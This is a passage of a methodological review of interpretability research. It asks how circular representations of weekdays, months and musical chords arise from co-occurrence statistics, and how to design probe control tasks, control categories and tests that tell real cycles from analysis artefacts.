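Storan and colleagues also found a circle unrelated to the calendar. They extracted the chords from Bach's 371 chorales and treated each chord as a word, which gave a text of about 24,000 words. They then studied the 24 major and minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music.

Music theory suggests two symmetries for these chords. Transposition moves every note up or down by the same amount, and inversion reverses the direction of every interval, which exchanges major and minor chords. If neither changes co-occurrence, 19 numbers determine the co-occurrence table, which would otherwise need 300. They accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual table ($R^2 = 0.822$). Storan and colleagues relabelled the chords at random 2,000 times, and none of the relabellings came near this value.

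Storan and colleagues tested several musically sensible ways to group the entries and found that they did not all do equally well. A grouping based on another well-known set of chord transformations, which also leaves 19 free numbers, scored only 0.442. Dropping inversion and keeping transposition raised the score slightly, to 0.830, but added seven free numbers.

In the first plane, the major chords form one circle and the minor chords another, interleaved with the first. The average cosine with the prediction was 0.98, against 0.40 for shuffled labels. Chords a perfect fifth apart are adjacent, so the order is the circle of fifths from music theory. Moving up a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, and seven of these turns add up to 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns.

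In Bach, C major appears near G major far more often than near C sharp major, so chord co-occurrence does not fall steadily as distance in semitones grows. The largest eigenvalue therefore belongs to the wave with $k=5$ instead of the one with $k=1$. Symmetry under a shift guarantees rings, but the order in the first plane depends on which members tend to occur together.

Chord names refer to pitches, not to moments or dates. The theorem that explains the circle of months also explains the circle of chords, so a circle that follows from co-occurrence is not in itself a sign of temporal content.

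### The part played by compression

The arrangement depends on both word statistics and how much a network has to compress them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it. They generated twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle, and varied the number of dimensions in the middle of the network.

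A linear autoencoder keeps the strongest principal components, so with few dimensions it placed the features in a circle. With a ReLU added at the output, the network still formed the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it put features in opposite pairs, so that one feature produced a negative signal for its partner, which the ReLU set to zero. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The circle disappeared with more dimensions, although the correlations in the data stayed the same.

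Prieto and colleagues then used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the" and "of", appeared in a passage. January appeared more often with February and December than with August, and the principal components of the month data formed a circle. The month vectors inside a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also formed a circle. Prieto and colleagues explain that overlap between vectors can help the network. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of one word helps the network reconstruct the other.

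As the number of dimensions in the network increased, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals still showed an ordered arrangement. A set with cyclic statistics can therefore form something close to a simplex. A model may show no circle for a category even if its training text contained the cyclic pattern.

A network can form circles even when its inputs are uncorrelated, so finding a circle doesn't show that word statistics produced it either. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still formed circles, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. A circle may come from what the network has to compute, the statistics of its input, or perhaps both.

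### How far this reaches into language models

Karkada and colleagues prove their theorems for word embeddings. Even for these, real data violate one simplifying assumption, because the co-occurrence matrix for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They give a version of the proof that allows for this, and report that the simpler theory still predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, though usually not their absolute size.

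For language models, the support is empirical. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, and the activations formed the predicted circle. When they left out the introductory words, "May" was out of place in every layer. With those words included, the distortion faded as the activations passed through the network. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that a theory with one vector per word cannot describe this.

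Tokenization also affects how similar activations are. Gemma splits years into single digits, so the shared digits in 1735, 1835 and 1935 give them similar activations regardless of any historical connection.

ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a second case. Its third layer contained the circle of fifths, with a cosine of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled labels. But Storan and colleagues chose that layer because it looked promising, and they estimated the prediction from the activations instead of from chord counts. The result therefore shows that the activations have the symmetry, but not that chord statistics produced it.

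Many categories will not have this symmetry. Storan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose months, chords and objects in the night sky because they could demonstrate the symmetry there. Continents have no obvious distance that could correspond to steps around a ring. Planets and card ranks have an order, but other associations, such as Earth with Mars or king with queen, may outweigh it.

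The days of the week are a less certain case than the months, because none of these three studies reports a co-occurrence table for them. The symmetry is plausible but probably imperfect, since people often mention Saturday and Sunday together as the weekend. In the worked example of the week, raising the Saturday-Sunday entry from 0.5 to 0.8 would split the leading pair of eigenvalues into about 1.50 and 1.33. A moderate weekend effect would therefore stretch the circle slightly without destroying it.

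Karkada and colleagues also found that the months still form a circle after all direct co-occurrences between them are removed, so those co-occurrences are not the only possible source of the circle.

The theory predicts positions only for the seven weekday names. Its formula gives a point for each member $j$, and one can draw a smooth curve through these points, but no weekday has $j=1.5$. The theory is therefore compatible with Gupta and colleagues' view that the days are discrete states, and they accept that correlations in training data can produce cyclic arrangements.

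## Which categories should serve as controls?

Word statistics can arrange both months and chords in a circle, so a researcher can't tell from the circle alone which property of a category produced it. To test whether a property matters, the researcher has to repeat the analysis on a category that lacks it.

A study of weekdays may need both a control task and a negative control category, because they rule out different explanations. A control task assigns random labels to the same words. If a probe scores as well as before, the score reflects what the probe can learn by itself. A negative control category is a different set of words, such as card ranks in their real order, put through the same analysis. If card ranks give the same result as days, the result doesn't depend on a cycle.

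### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. No model could have picked this up from text, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

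$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on true labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the true tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe may therefore do slightly better on the real task because it memorizes better. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Stanford NLP's plain-language account of the work, points out that nobody would conclude a camera had learned to classify its pictures just because a network can be trained to classify them.

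How much a control task helps with weekdays depends on what the probe is trained to predict. If it predicts the day, the true label is the word itself, and shuffling the labels among the days only renames the classes. The probe will do equally well on both tasks, so selectivity will be near zero whatever the model represents.

A probe might be trained to tell days from other words, and a control probe trained on random labels for the same words. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's. If the same words appear in training and testing, a linear probe with thousands of weights can memorise random labels as well as true ones, so selectivity will be low even if the days do share a component. If the test words are new, the control probe cannot predict their random labels. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some training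 and test sets had no word sequences in common. The control probe then did worse than guessing the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. Reporting both scores is clearer than reporting only the difference.

A property that varies from sentence to sentence, such as the hour of the day, needs a different kind of random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for probes that separate successful from failed states at different positions in a chain of reasoning. One gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the true labels within each position, so a probe can learn only how often states there succeed. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, on average by 0.28 for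 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for weekdays could shuffle the hours among sentences about the same day. A probe could still learn that people write about Friday evenings more than Friday mornings, but not which hour a particular sentence describes.

### Arguments about control tasks

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a standard baseline, and these tasks catch errors. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe seemed to find the colour of an object in the activations of all six models tested. With random labels, the probe scored as high or higher in every model (0.882 against 0.824 with the real labels in one Llama model), so the paper withdrew all six findings.

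Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random labels remove the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common one for unknown words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

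They propose a control function instead, which replaces each activation with something less informative, such as a fixed vector for the same word that ignores the sentence, and they measure how much information about the label is lost. For parts of speech, the loss was small. The activations of BERT, another early model, beat fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. Still, the idea suggests a useful check on a weekday ring, running the same analysis on the tokens' starting vectors. If the ring is already there, the layers above may only have preserved it.

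A probe's score on random labels depends partly on how easily it can recognise words in a given network's activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced a trained GPT-2 with one that had random weights. A linear probe's score on random part-of-speech tags fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and that of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar between layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The same problem arises when comparing the weekday ring across layers.

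Control tasks may also not suit every probe. Belinkov considers them best suited to properties of single words, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) rejects them for a probe that counts characters, on the grounds that recognising the token would not help such a probe. Control tasks are still useful, but even a perfect one would leave the main question about weekdays open, because it can show that the activations contain an order, but the same might be true of any well-known list.

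### From a claim to a category

A control category takes more thought than a control task, because nobody can produce one by shuffling labels. A reasonable procedure has three steps.

1. State the claim so that it names one property. "The model represents time in a circle" names two, and each needs its own controls.
2. List the target's other properties, including dull ones such as capital letters.
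3. Look for categories that share as many of these as possible and lack the property in the claim.

Geological periods are a promising control for the claim that the ring reflects a cycle, because they are capitalised, ordered and temporal but do not form a cycle. If the claim is that the ring reflects time, a better control is a cycle that is not temporal, such as musical keys.

The table sorts some candidates by three properties, with the number of members in brackets.

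| | No order | Open order | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, temporal | None obvious | Geological periods (12 since the start of the Cambrian) | Days (7), months (12), seasons (4), zodiac signs (12) |
| Closed, not temporal | Continents (7) | Card ranks (13), planets (8) | Compass points (4 or 8), major keys (12) |
| Open, temporal | None obvious | Decades | Holidays |
| Open, not temporal | Animals | Whole numbers | Hues |

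The two gaps are probably unavoidable. Names for things that happen at different times can be sorted by time, so they have an order. Researchers therefore cannot use an unordered set to test for temporal content and have to compare two ordered sets or two cycles.

Comparing continents, a closed set, with animals, an open one, tests whether closed membership matters. The 25-category result on Manifund would be easier to interpret if it included this comparison. Decades are an open set because there is always another one, but a researcher can close the set by using only those of the twentieth century.

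### Awkward cases

Few of these categories fit their cells neatly. Zodiac signs are cyclic and tied to dates, so although they can look like a non-calendar control, their separation is not evidence against either a cyclic or a temporal interpretation. It can show only that the result isn't limited to the usual calendar words.

Card ranks have a simple open order except for the ace, which may be high or low. Some versions of rummy let a run continue from king through ace to two, which makes the ranks a cycle. Leaving out the ace solves this and leaves twelve ranks, the same as the number of months. But nine of the twelve are number words, and Feucht and colleagues describe how models represent numbers with waves of several periods, including ten. A wave of period ten would spread the ranks from two to ten over 288 degrees of a circle, for reasons unrelated to cards.

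Months have a linear order from 1 to 12 as well as a cyclic one, since people often write March as 3. According to the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B also adds months with the mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers. The numbers from 1 to 12 are a poor control for months, both for these reasons and because they are also the hours on a clock.

Ambiguous words, such as "March", "May", "spring", "fall", "orange" and "Mercury", are a problem in several categories. A researcher can drop these words, filter them as Storan and colleagues did with "may", or write prompts that make the intended sense clear.

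Seasons and the four main compass points have too few members to make good controls. Four items can be ordered around a ring in only three ways, ignoring starting point and direction, so a random arrangement has a one in three chance of being correct. Using eight compass points is worse, because "northeast" contains the names of both its neighbours and a ring might reflect only spelling. People also tend to say "north, south, east and west", which is not the order around the compass.

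Karkada and colleagues class the colour wheel and calendar time as periodic, and number lines and historical time as open. But the best-known list of colours, the rainbow, runs from red to violet and needs purple to join its ends into a circle. Colour names also vary in lightness.

Major keys have different problems as a control. Every key's name ends in the same token, "major", and a lone letter such as "G" has many uses besides naming a key. There are seven note letters, A to G, just as there are seven weekdays, but the letters are also in alphabetical order, so they too have both a cyclic and an open order. Storan and colleagues found their circle of fifths in models trained on chord sequences, which doesn't show that a model trained on English has one.

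Even continents are an imperfect unordered control, because they have positions on a globe and longitude is cyclic. The seven deadly sins might be a better unordered set of seven, although their names aren't capitalized as weekdays are. The names of Snow White's dwarfs are capitalized, but most of them are ordinary adjectives.

### When the confound matches the label

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in Qwen3-14B between deductive reasoning (applying rules), inductive reasoning (generalising from cases) and abductive reasoning (picking the best explanation). They used 250 questions of each kind, but each kind came from a different benchmark, so the categories differed in more than the type of reasoning. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 told the three apart with 100% accuracy.

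The benchmarks also differed in style, and the abductive one offered two answer options while the other two offered four. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict the activations from the question's source, the number of options and the response length, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on what was left scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

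That conclusion goes too far. Each benchmark supplied only one kind of reasoning, so grouping the examples by source was the same as grouping them by kind of reasoning. Subtracting everything the source predicts removes the average difference between the three groups, whatever caused it. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had represented the kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove real signal and leave a milder version, without the source, to future work.

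The probe was still almost perfectly accurate on the four-option questions alone, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. The paper also reports that a probe given only the number of options scored 33.3%, but it should have scored about two thirds by recognising every abductive question and guessing between the other kinds.

The study does show that accuracy can be perfect even if the model does not distinguish the kinds of reasoning at all. The same could easily happen with weekdays. If every day appears in "The meeting is on Tuesday" and every planet in "The telescope pointed at Jupiter", the template and the category match exactly. No later correction can separate them, so the researcher has to prevent this when writing the prompts.

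### What to match

The following properties seem the most important to match, or at least to measure.

- Number of members. The share of variance in the first two principal components depends on the number of members, so it is comparable only between sets of equal size. Small sets also leave little for testing. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes that holding out one weekday leaves just six to fit a probe on. Dropping members can equalise two sets, but seven consecutive months no longer make a cycle.
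- Tokens per name. Researchers often take the activation at a name's last token. For "Tuesday" this may be the whole name, but for "Sagittarius" and "Aquarius" it may be a shared ending. The Manifund applicant suspects that name length affected some patching results.
- Frequency. A model has seen "October" far more often than "Ordovician", and its activations for rare names may be less reliable. Counts from a public corpus will do for a rough match.
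- Capitalisation. Days, months and planets have capital letters, while seasons, compass points and colours usually don't. Putting every name at the start of a sentence removes the difference.
- Prompt template. Every name should appear in the same templates if possible.
- Recitation. Children learn the days and the planets as lists, but nobody recites the animals. One can count how often the whole list appears in order in a large collection of text.

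Planet names need some care as controls because some have other meanings. A neutral template such as "The next word is Mercury" leaves it unclear whether Mercury is the planet or the metal. "One of the planets is Mercury" makes this clear, but it also names the category. That spoils a test of whether planets stand apart from other words, because the word "planets" in the prompt could itself cause the separation. It does less harm to a test of how the planets are arranged among themselves, because subtracting the category's average removes any shift that the template gives to all the planets alike.

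A control can also be matched too closely. If people recited a list in a loop, so that the first name regularly followed the last, its co-occurrences would be cyclic, which is the property a negative control should lack. The control should therefore match the cyclic category in how much people recite it overall, but not in the link between the last name and the first.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, an unreviewed paper on detecting leaked test questions, gives a strict standard for a comparison set. Someone who sees only the text of an item should be unable to guess which set it came from. Some benchmarks can nearly meet this standard, because people can write a second set of questions to match the first. The days of the week have no such matching set, and "Tuesday" will always be recognisable as a day, so control categories can only match the target approximately.

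Braun's other suggestion, which is easier to apply, is to add a second control besides random labels: the best classifier one can build from the surface differences between the two sets. For days and planets, this classifier would use only length, frequency, capital letters and number of tokens. If it separated the two sets as well as a probe on the activations did, the probe's success would be no evidence about either concept.

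### Several controls, and one that should succeed

If the days of the week form a ring and the planets don't, the planets' lack of a cycle might explain the difference, but so might their extra member, their rarer names, or the other senses that at least two of those names have. Card ranks and geological periods have different confounds from the planets and from each other. If all three categories fail to form a ring, no single confound is a good explanation.

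More prompts can't make up for a lack of categories. A thousand sentences about planets give precise centroids for the planets, but they are still one category. Suppose a study has $k$ cyclic and $m$ non-cyclic categories, and that the score has nothing to do with cycles, so every ranking of the categories is equally likely. The chance that all the cyclic ones come out on top is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{k+m}{k}}.$$

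If the ranking were random, a single cyclic category would rank above a single control half the time, so finding that days score higher than planets is about as informative as a coin toss. With three of each, all the cyclic categories would rank above all the controls one time in twenty. These figures are only a guide, because nobody chooses categories at random, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing some results can get any ranking. Fixing the list in advance helps prevent this.

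*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to a different claim, that part of a model's activations is specific to logic. The researchers tested this by running the same interventions on other tasks, including word recall, general knowledge, matrix puzzles and multiplication, and on ordinary next-word prediction. If the interventions affected logic but none of these controls, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim than if multiplication were the only control.

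Controls add uncertainty of their own. In Braun's study, the correction estimated from the comparison data varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much between random splits as the null distribution it was tested against. Allowing for this raised a $p$-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. In a comparison of seven days with eight planets, the planets may well contribute half the noise in the difference.

A failure to find a ring also needs a positive control, because the analysis could miss a ring if the layer is wrong, the prompts are poor, or there are too few names. The Manifund applicant's patching result for planets was not distinguishable from chance ($p = 0.17$), but it used only six items, so it is little evidence that the planets are different.

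Days and months are the obvious positive controls, since several groups have found that language models represent them as rings. However, they can't be used to test whether an analysis would detect continuous movement around a ring, because, according to Gupta and colleagues, the days are seven separate states.

Hues are probably the best non-temporal cycle to use as a control. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. The loop appeared in OpenAI's text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, so other models may not have it.

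*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) found colour structure in language model activations, but it appeared and faded across layers. Taste peaked first, then pitch, colour and emotion. A colour circle might therefore be missing at the layer where the weekday ring is clearest.

### A complete design

If the plane that shows the weekday ring is specific to cyclic concepts, other cyclic categories should also form rings in that plane, and categories without a cycle should not. Finding that months form a ring in some other plane would support neither prediction.

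The researcher chooses a layer using only the days, fits the plane to the weekday centroids from half of the templates, and keeps that plane fixed. The researcher then uses the days in the other half of the templates to check that the ring is stable. This check can't count as evidence for the claim, because the plane was chosen to suit the days.

Nine other categories then go through the same steps. Months, hues and note letters are cyclic. The other six are geological periods, the decades of the twentieth century, card ranks from two to king, planets, continents and a dozen animals. Every name appears in the same neutral templates, and again in templates that mention its category.

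For a category with $n$ members, let $x_j$ be the centroid of member $j$ minus the category's average, and let $(p_j, q_j)$ be its coordinates in the weekday plane. The share of the category's variation that lies in the plane is

$$V = \frac{\sum_j (p_j^2 + q_j^2)}{\sum_j \|x_j\|^2}.$$

If a category varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, $V$ would be about 0.05%. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 0.05% is too low a baseline. The six non-cyclic categories provide a more realistic one.

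For the ordered categories, the next question is how closely the points in the plane match an evenly spaced ring:

$$R = \max_{\pm}\ \frac{\left|\sum_j (p_j + i q_j)\, e^{\pm 2\pi i j/n}\right|^2}{n\sum_j (p_j^2 + q_j^2)}.$$

$R$ is 1 when the points form a regular polygon in the right order. It doesn't depend on the starting point or the direction, which is necessary because no colour corresponds to Monday. When $V$ is close to zero, $R$ describes only noise. A permutation null can show how high $R$ gets by chance.

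$R$ can be high even for an open curve. The horseshoe from the open version of the invented week scores 0.95 in its own plane. So the researcher also needs to compare the distance from the last member to the first with the average distance between neighbours. The ratio is 1 for a regular ring and about 2.1 for that horseshoe.

A low score for a cyclic category in the weekday plane is informative only if the category forms a ring in its own best plane at the same layer. If hues form such a ring but score low in the weekday plane, the model represents the colour circle in a different plane. Without that ring, the layer has no colour circle to find, so hues should be excluded from the test.

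The possible results lead to different conclusions:

- If months, hues and note letters have high $V$ and form closed rings, and the other six have low $V$, the claim holds for that layer of that model. If all nine rankings were equally likely, the three cyclic categories would have the highest $V$ one time in 84.
- If only the months join the days, the plane may be specific to the calendar. The hues and note letters are what separates this case from the last one.
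- If geological periods and decades also have high $V$, the plane probably has to do with time, whether or not it is cyclic.
- If card ranks and planets do too, it may reflect position in a list.
- If continents and animals vary in the plane as much as months do, it is not specific to anything on the list of candidates.
- If none of the nine has high $V$, although the hues and months form rings elsewhere, the plane belongs to the weekdays alone.

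The last result may be the most likely, because the co-occurrence theory derives a circle for each set of names separately and gives no reason for two circles to share a plane.

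## How can a real cycle be told from one that the analysis produced?

If each set of names has its own plane, a researcher has to search for that plane, and the search can find a circle even in a set that has no cycle. Some methods produce a circle from any data, and others bend a line until it resembles a circle.

### A circle of continents

Names with no order form a simplex, and a simplex contains a ring for every order anyone cares to name. To see why, give each of $n$ members its own axis, and place it at 1 on that axis and at 0 on all the others. Now choose any cyclic order and let $t_j$ be the place of member $j$ in it. The two vectors with entries

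$$c_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\cos\frac{2\pi t_j}{n}, \qquad s_j = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\sin\frac{2\pi t_j}{n}$$

have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they span a plane. In this plane, member $j$ lies at $(c_j, s_j)$, which is a corner of a regular polygon, and the polygon runs through the members in the chosen order.

The seven continents have 360 possible cyclic orders, so if their representations form a regular simplex, there are 360 planes that each show them as a perfect heptagon in a different order. Someone who looks for a "circle of continents" in alphabetical order (Africa, Antarctica, Asia, Europe, North America, Oceania, South America) will find one. Its plane would hold a third of the variance, like every other plane in the simplex, so it would not look suspicious.

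Any method that uses the labels to choose the plane risks producing the cycle itself. One example is the circular probe that Engels and colleagues fitted to their weekday questions, a linear map from the first five principal components to a unit circle, with day $j$ assigned to the point $(\cos(2\pi j/7), \sin(2\pi j/7))$. They used only five components to avoid overfitting, and they used the probe to intervene on the circle, not to prove that it exists.

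Using only five components does little to constrain a probe for seven days, though, because the differences between seven centroids span only six dimensions. If all five components described such differences, a probe fitted to the centroids would explain five sixths of the variation in its targets, averaged over every possible order of the days. The figure is lower in the actual task, where some of the components reflect the number of days to be added. For twelve months the average would be 5/11, or 45%. A good fit on the data used for fitting is therefore almost no evidence of a real cycle for days, and only somewhat better evidence for months.

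### Bent lines and smooth noise

Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it can't arrange the points in a circle to match them. But it can bend a sequence with two ends into a horseshoe, as the earlier comparison of an open week with a cyclic one showed.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) analysed the 2005 roll call votes of the US House of Representatives with multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map. They showed that a horseshoe appears when the data have a hidden order and only the short distances carry information. The open version of the invented week has this property. All pairs of days at least three steps apart have the same co-occurrence, so Monday is as far from Sunday as from Thursday. On a straight line, Sunday would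 be twice as far. A straight line can't fit both the short and the long distances, so the line on the map bends.

A plot of the second and third components can look even more like a ring. Suppose the components of an open week are cosine waves that complete one, two and three half-cycles from Monday to Sunday. In a plot of the second and third, the days go round the centre by more than a full turn, so the ends of the line overlap. The days are in calendar order by angle, except that Sunday and Monday are swapped.

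The weekday ring in GPT-2 also appears in the second and third components, but an open sequence of days probably doesn't explain it. If the week were represented as an open sequence, the first component would separate early days from late ones. In GPT-2, the first component is a general intensity instead.

Smooth noise can also produce apparent cycles. If nearby points in a sequence have similar values for any reason, the covariance between two points depends mainly on the distance between them, and the principal components are approximately waves, even if none of the original measurements oscillates. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) describe this problem in population genetics in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*. In many species, neighbouring populations have similar gene frequencies, which creates periodic shapes in maps of the principal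 components. These shapes make the traces of actual migrations harder to recognise.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with large recordings. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on work by Shinn, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the methods used to analyse these recordings optimise particular statistical features of the data, and that the most intuitive reading of the result can be wrong. In language models, the risk is probably greatest for long sequences such as years, hours or positions in a text.

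### A held-out member that isn't held out

Holding out one day of the week at a time seems like a good safeguard. The researcher fits a probe to six days, uses it to predict the position of the seventh, and repeats this for each day. A probe that had only memorised the six would not be expected to place the seventh correctly.

But this reasoning fails if the researcher first subtracts the average of all seven days and then fits a linear probe without a constant term. After the subtraction, the seven vectors add up to zero, so the held-out vector is minus the sum of the others. If the probe $w$ gives each of the other days its correct label $y_j$, then

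$$x_n = -\sum_{j<n} x_j,$$

$$w^\top x_n = -\sum_{j<n} w^\top x_j = -\sum_{j<n} y_j = y_n.$$

The last step holds because the cosines of equally spaced angles around a full circle add up to zero, and so do the sines. The average of all seven days therefore leaks the held-out day's position to the probe, which predicts it perfectly for any ordering of the days, even a random one.

To stop the leak, the researcher must compute the average from the six remaining days and give the probe a constant term. The probe should then do worse than random guessing on an unordered set, whose members form a simplex. In a simplex, the direction from the average of the six to the missing member is perpendicular to every difference among the six. A probe with the smallest weights that fit the six has zero weight along this direction, so it predicts the average of their labels for the missing member. This average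 is $-y_n/6$, which lies directly opposite the correct position, $y_n$.

### Six tests on three invented weeks

The unordered, open and cyclic weeks invented earlier are useful for checking tests because the right answer is known. The table shows the results of six tests on these weeks, using only their co-occurrence entries and no noise. "Seam" means the step from Sunday back to Monday.

| Test | No order | Open order | Cycle |
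|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the calendar tour over the next shortest tour | 0% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Seam, as a multiple of the average step between neighbours (first two components) | Arbitrary | 2.1 | 1 |
| How much of each of the first two components is a single wave around the week | Arbitrary | 94%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| Fit to a circulant matrix ($R^2$) | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Held-out days recovered, with the leak | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
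| Held-out days recovered, without the leak | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

**The shortest closed tour.** The shortest route through all seven days and back to the start follows the calendar in the open week as well as the cyclic one, so this test can detect an order but not a cycle. The margin over the next shortest tour is also worth reporting, because swapping two neighbouring days in the cyclic week lengthens the tour by only 7.6%, and moderate noise could change the result. On a perfectly straight line, 16 tours tie for shortest, including the calendar tour. The test is also uninformative if the researcher used the labels to choose the plane, because that choice itself makes the calendar tour the shortest.

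The most direct test of closure is to compare the seam, which is the step from Sunday back to Monday or from December back to January, with the other steps. If the seam is the longest step in a single set of centroids, that isn't enough to show that the ring is open. On a closed ring with even noise, this would happen one time in seven for weekdays and one time in twelve for months. It is better to recompute the centroids from random samples of the prompts and see how much the seam's length varies. The researcher should also check the step from Saturday to Sunday, since many calendars begin the week on Sunday.

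In the ring that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, no step exceeds 60 degrees, whereas the open week has a gap of 91 degrees between its two ends. This is good evidence that the ring closes in the plane where they measured it, provided that plane was chosen without using the labels.

A cycle should produce pairs of equal eigenvalues, but noise can separate them, so a study needs to measure how stable they are. To get error bars for the months, Storan and colleagues cut their Wikipedia text into 40 segments, then 300 times drew 40 segments at random with replacement and recomputed the eigenvalues. They also measured how much of each component is a wave that goes once around the year. This was 99% for the first component and 86% for the second, compared with an average of 17% for a random component. However, the open week also has high figures on this measure.

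Storan and colleagues fitted a circulant matrix to the co-occurrences of the months by averaging the entries at each distance around the cycle. This method gives a perfect score to a set with no order, because a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all equal is circulant however the items are arranged. Shuffling the labels would reveal the problem, since the score would stay the same.

The fit also has trouble distinguishing a cycle from an open order. In both, co-occurrence can depend on how far apart two months are in the list from January to December, but in a cycle, months eleven steps apart must also count the same as months one step apart. Fitting the months by distance along the list takes twelve averages, and fitting them by distance around the year takes seven. The two fits differ only in how they treat the 15 of the 66 pairs that are more than six places apart in the list. Those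 pairs provide nearly all the evidence about whether the order closes into a cycle, and an overall $R^2$ gives them too little weight.

A better approach is to fit both versions to part of the text and see which predicts the rest better. Storan and colleagues did something similar with their chords, splitting the 371 chorales in half and comparing eight hypotheses about the co-occurrence table. The unrestricted table predicted the held-out half slightly better than the version that is symmetrical under transposition and inversion. But the symmetrical version reached a cosine of 0.892 after 12 chorales, and the unrestricted table needed about 50 to match it. Assuming the symmetry therefore reduces accuracy only slightly and requires much less data, as one would expect if the symmetry is approximately real.

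Without the leak, holding out members is the most informative test in the table, because it gives each of the three weeks a different score. In the open week, the probe places a held-out Monday close to Tuesday and a held-out Sunday close to Saturday, since each has a neighbour on only one side. In the cycle, every day has two neighbours, and the probe places each held-out day in the right direction, at 56% of the correct distance from the centre.

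*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* comes closest to running this test on real models. The researchers fitted probes to the starting vectors of the names, holding out each name in turn. Their probe builds every member's label from sine waves and learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave, so it can predict a label it has never seen. In all six models, it recovered six of the seven days and eleven of the twelve months.

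The one error was always Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it was always Sunday or December. An open order should cause errors at both ends, so this pattern looks more like a fault in the probe. The researchers suspect that the probe can't handle the value zero.

Still, the result is weak evidence for a cycle. The probe's frequencies are learned, so the sequence need not close after seven steps. The probe also recovered between five and eight of the ten number words from "one" to "ten", which do not form a cycle. And the paper reports the best held-out accuracy, so some of the success may come from choosing favourable settings.

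### Comparing rival shapes

Most of these tests ask whether the data fit a circle, when it would be more useful to ask whether they fit a circle better than something else. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built a method for this. The researcher writes down the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ that a shape would put between any two labels, and the method looks for a linear map $W$ that reproduces these distances. It minimises

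$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2.$$

The score, called stress, measures how far the distances between new activations depart from the ideal ones:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W\hat{x}_i - W\hat{x}_j\| - \hat{d}_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^2}.$$

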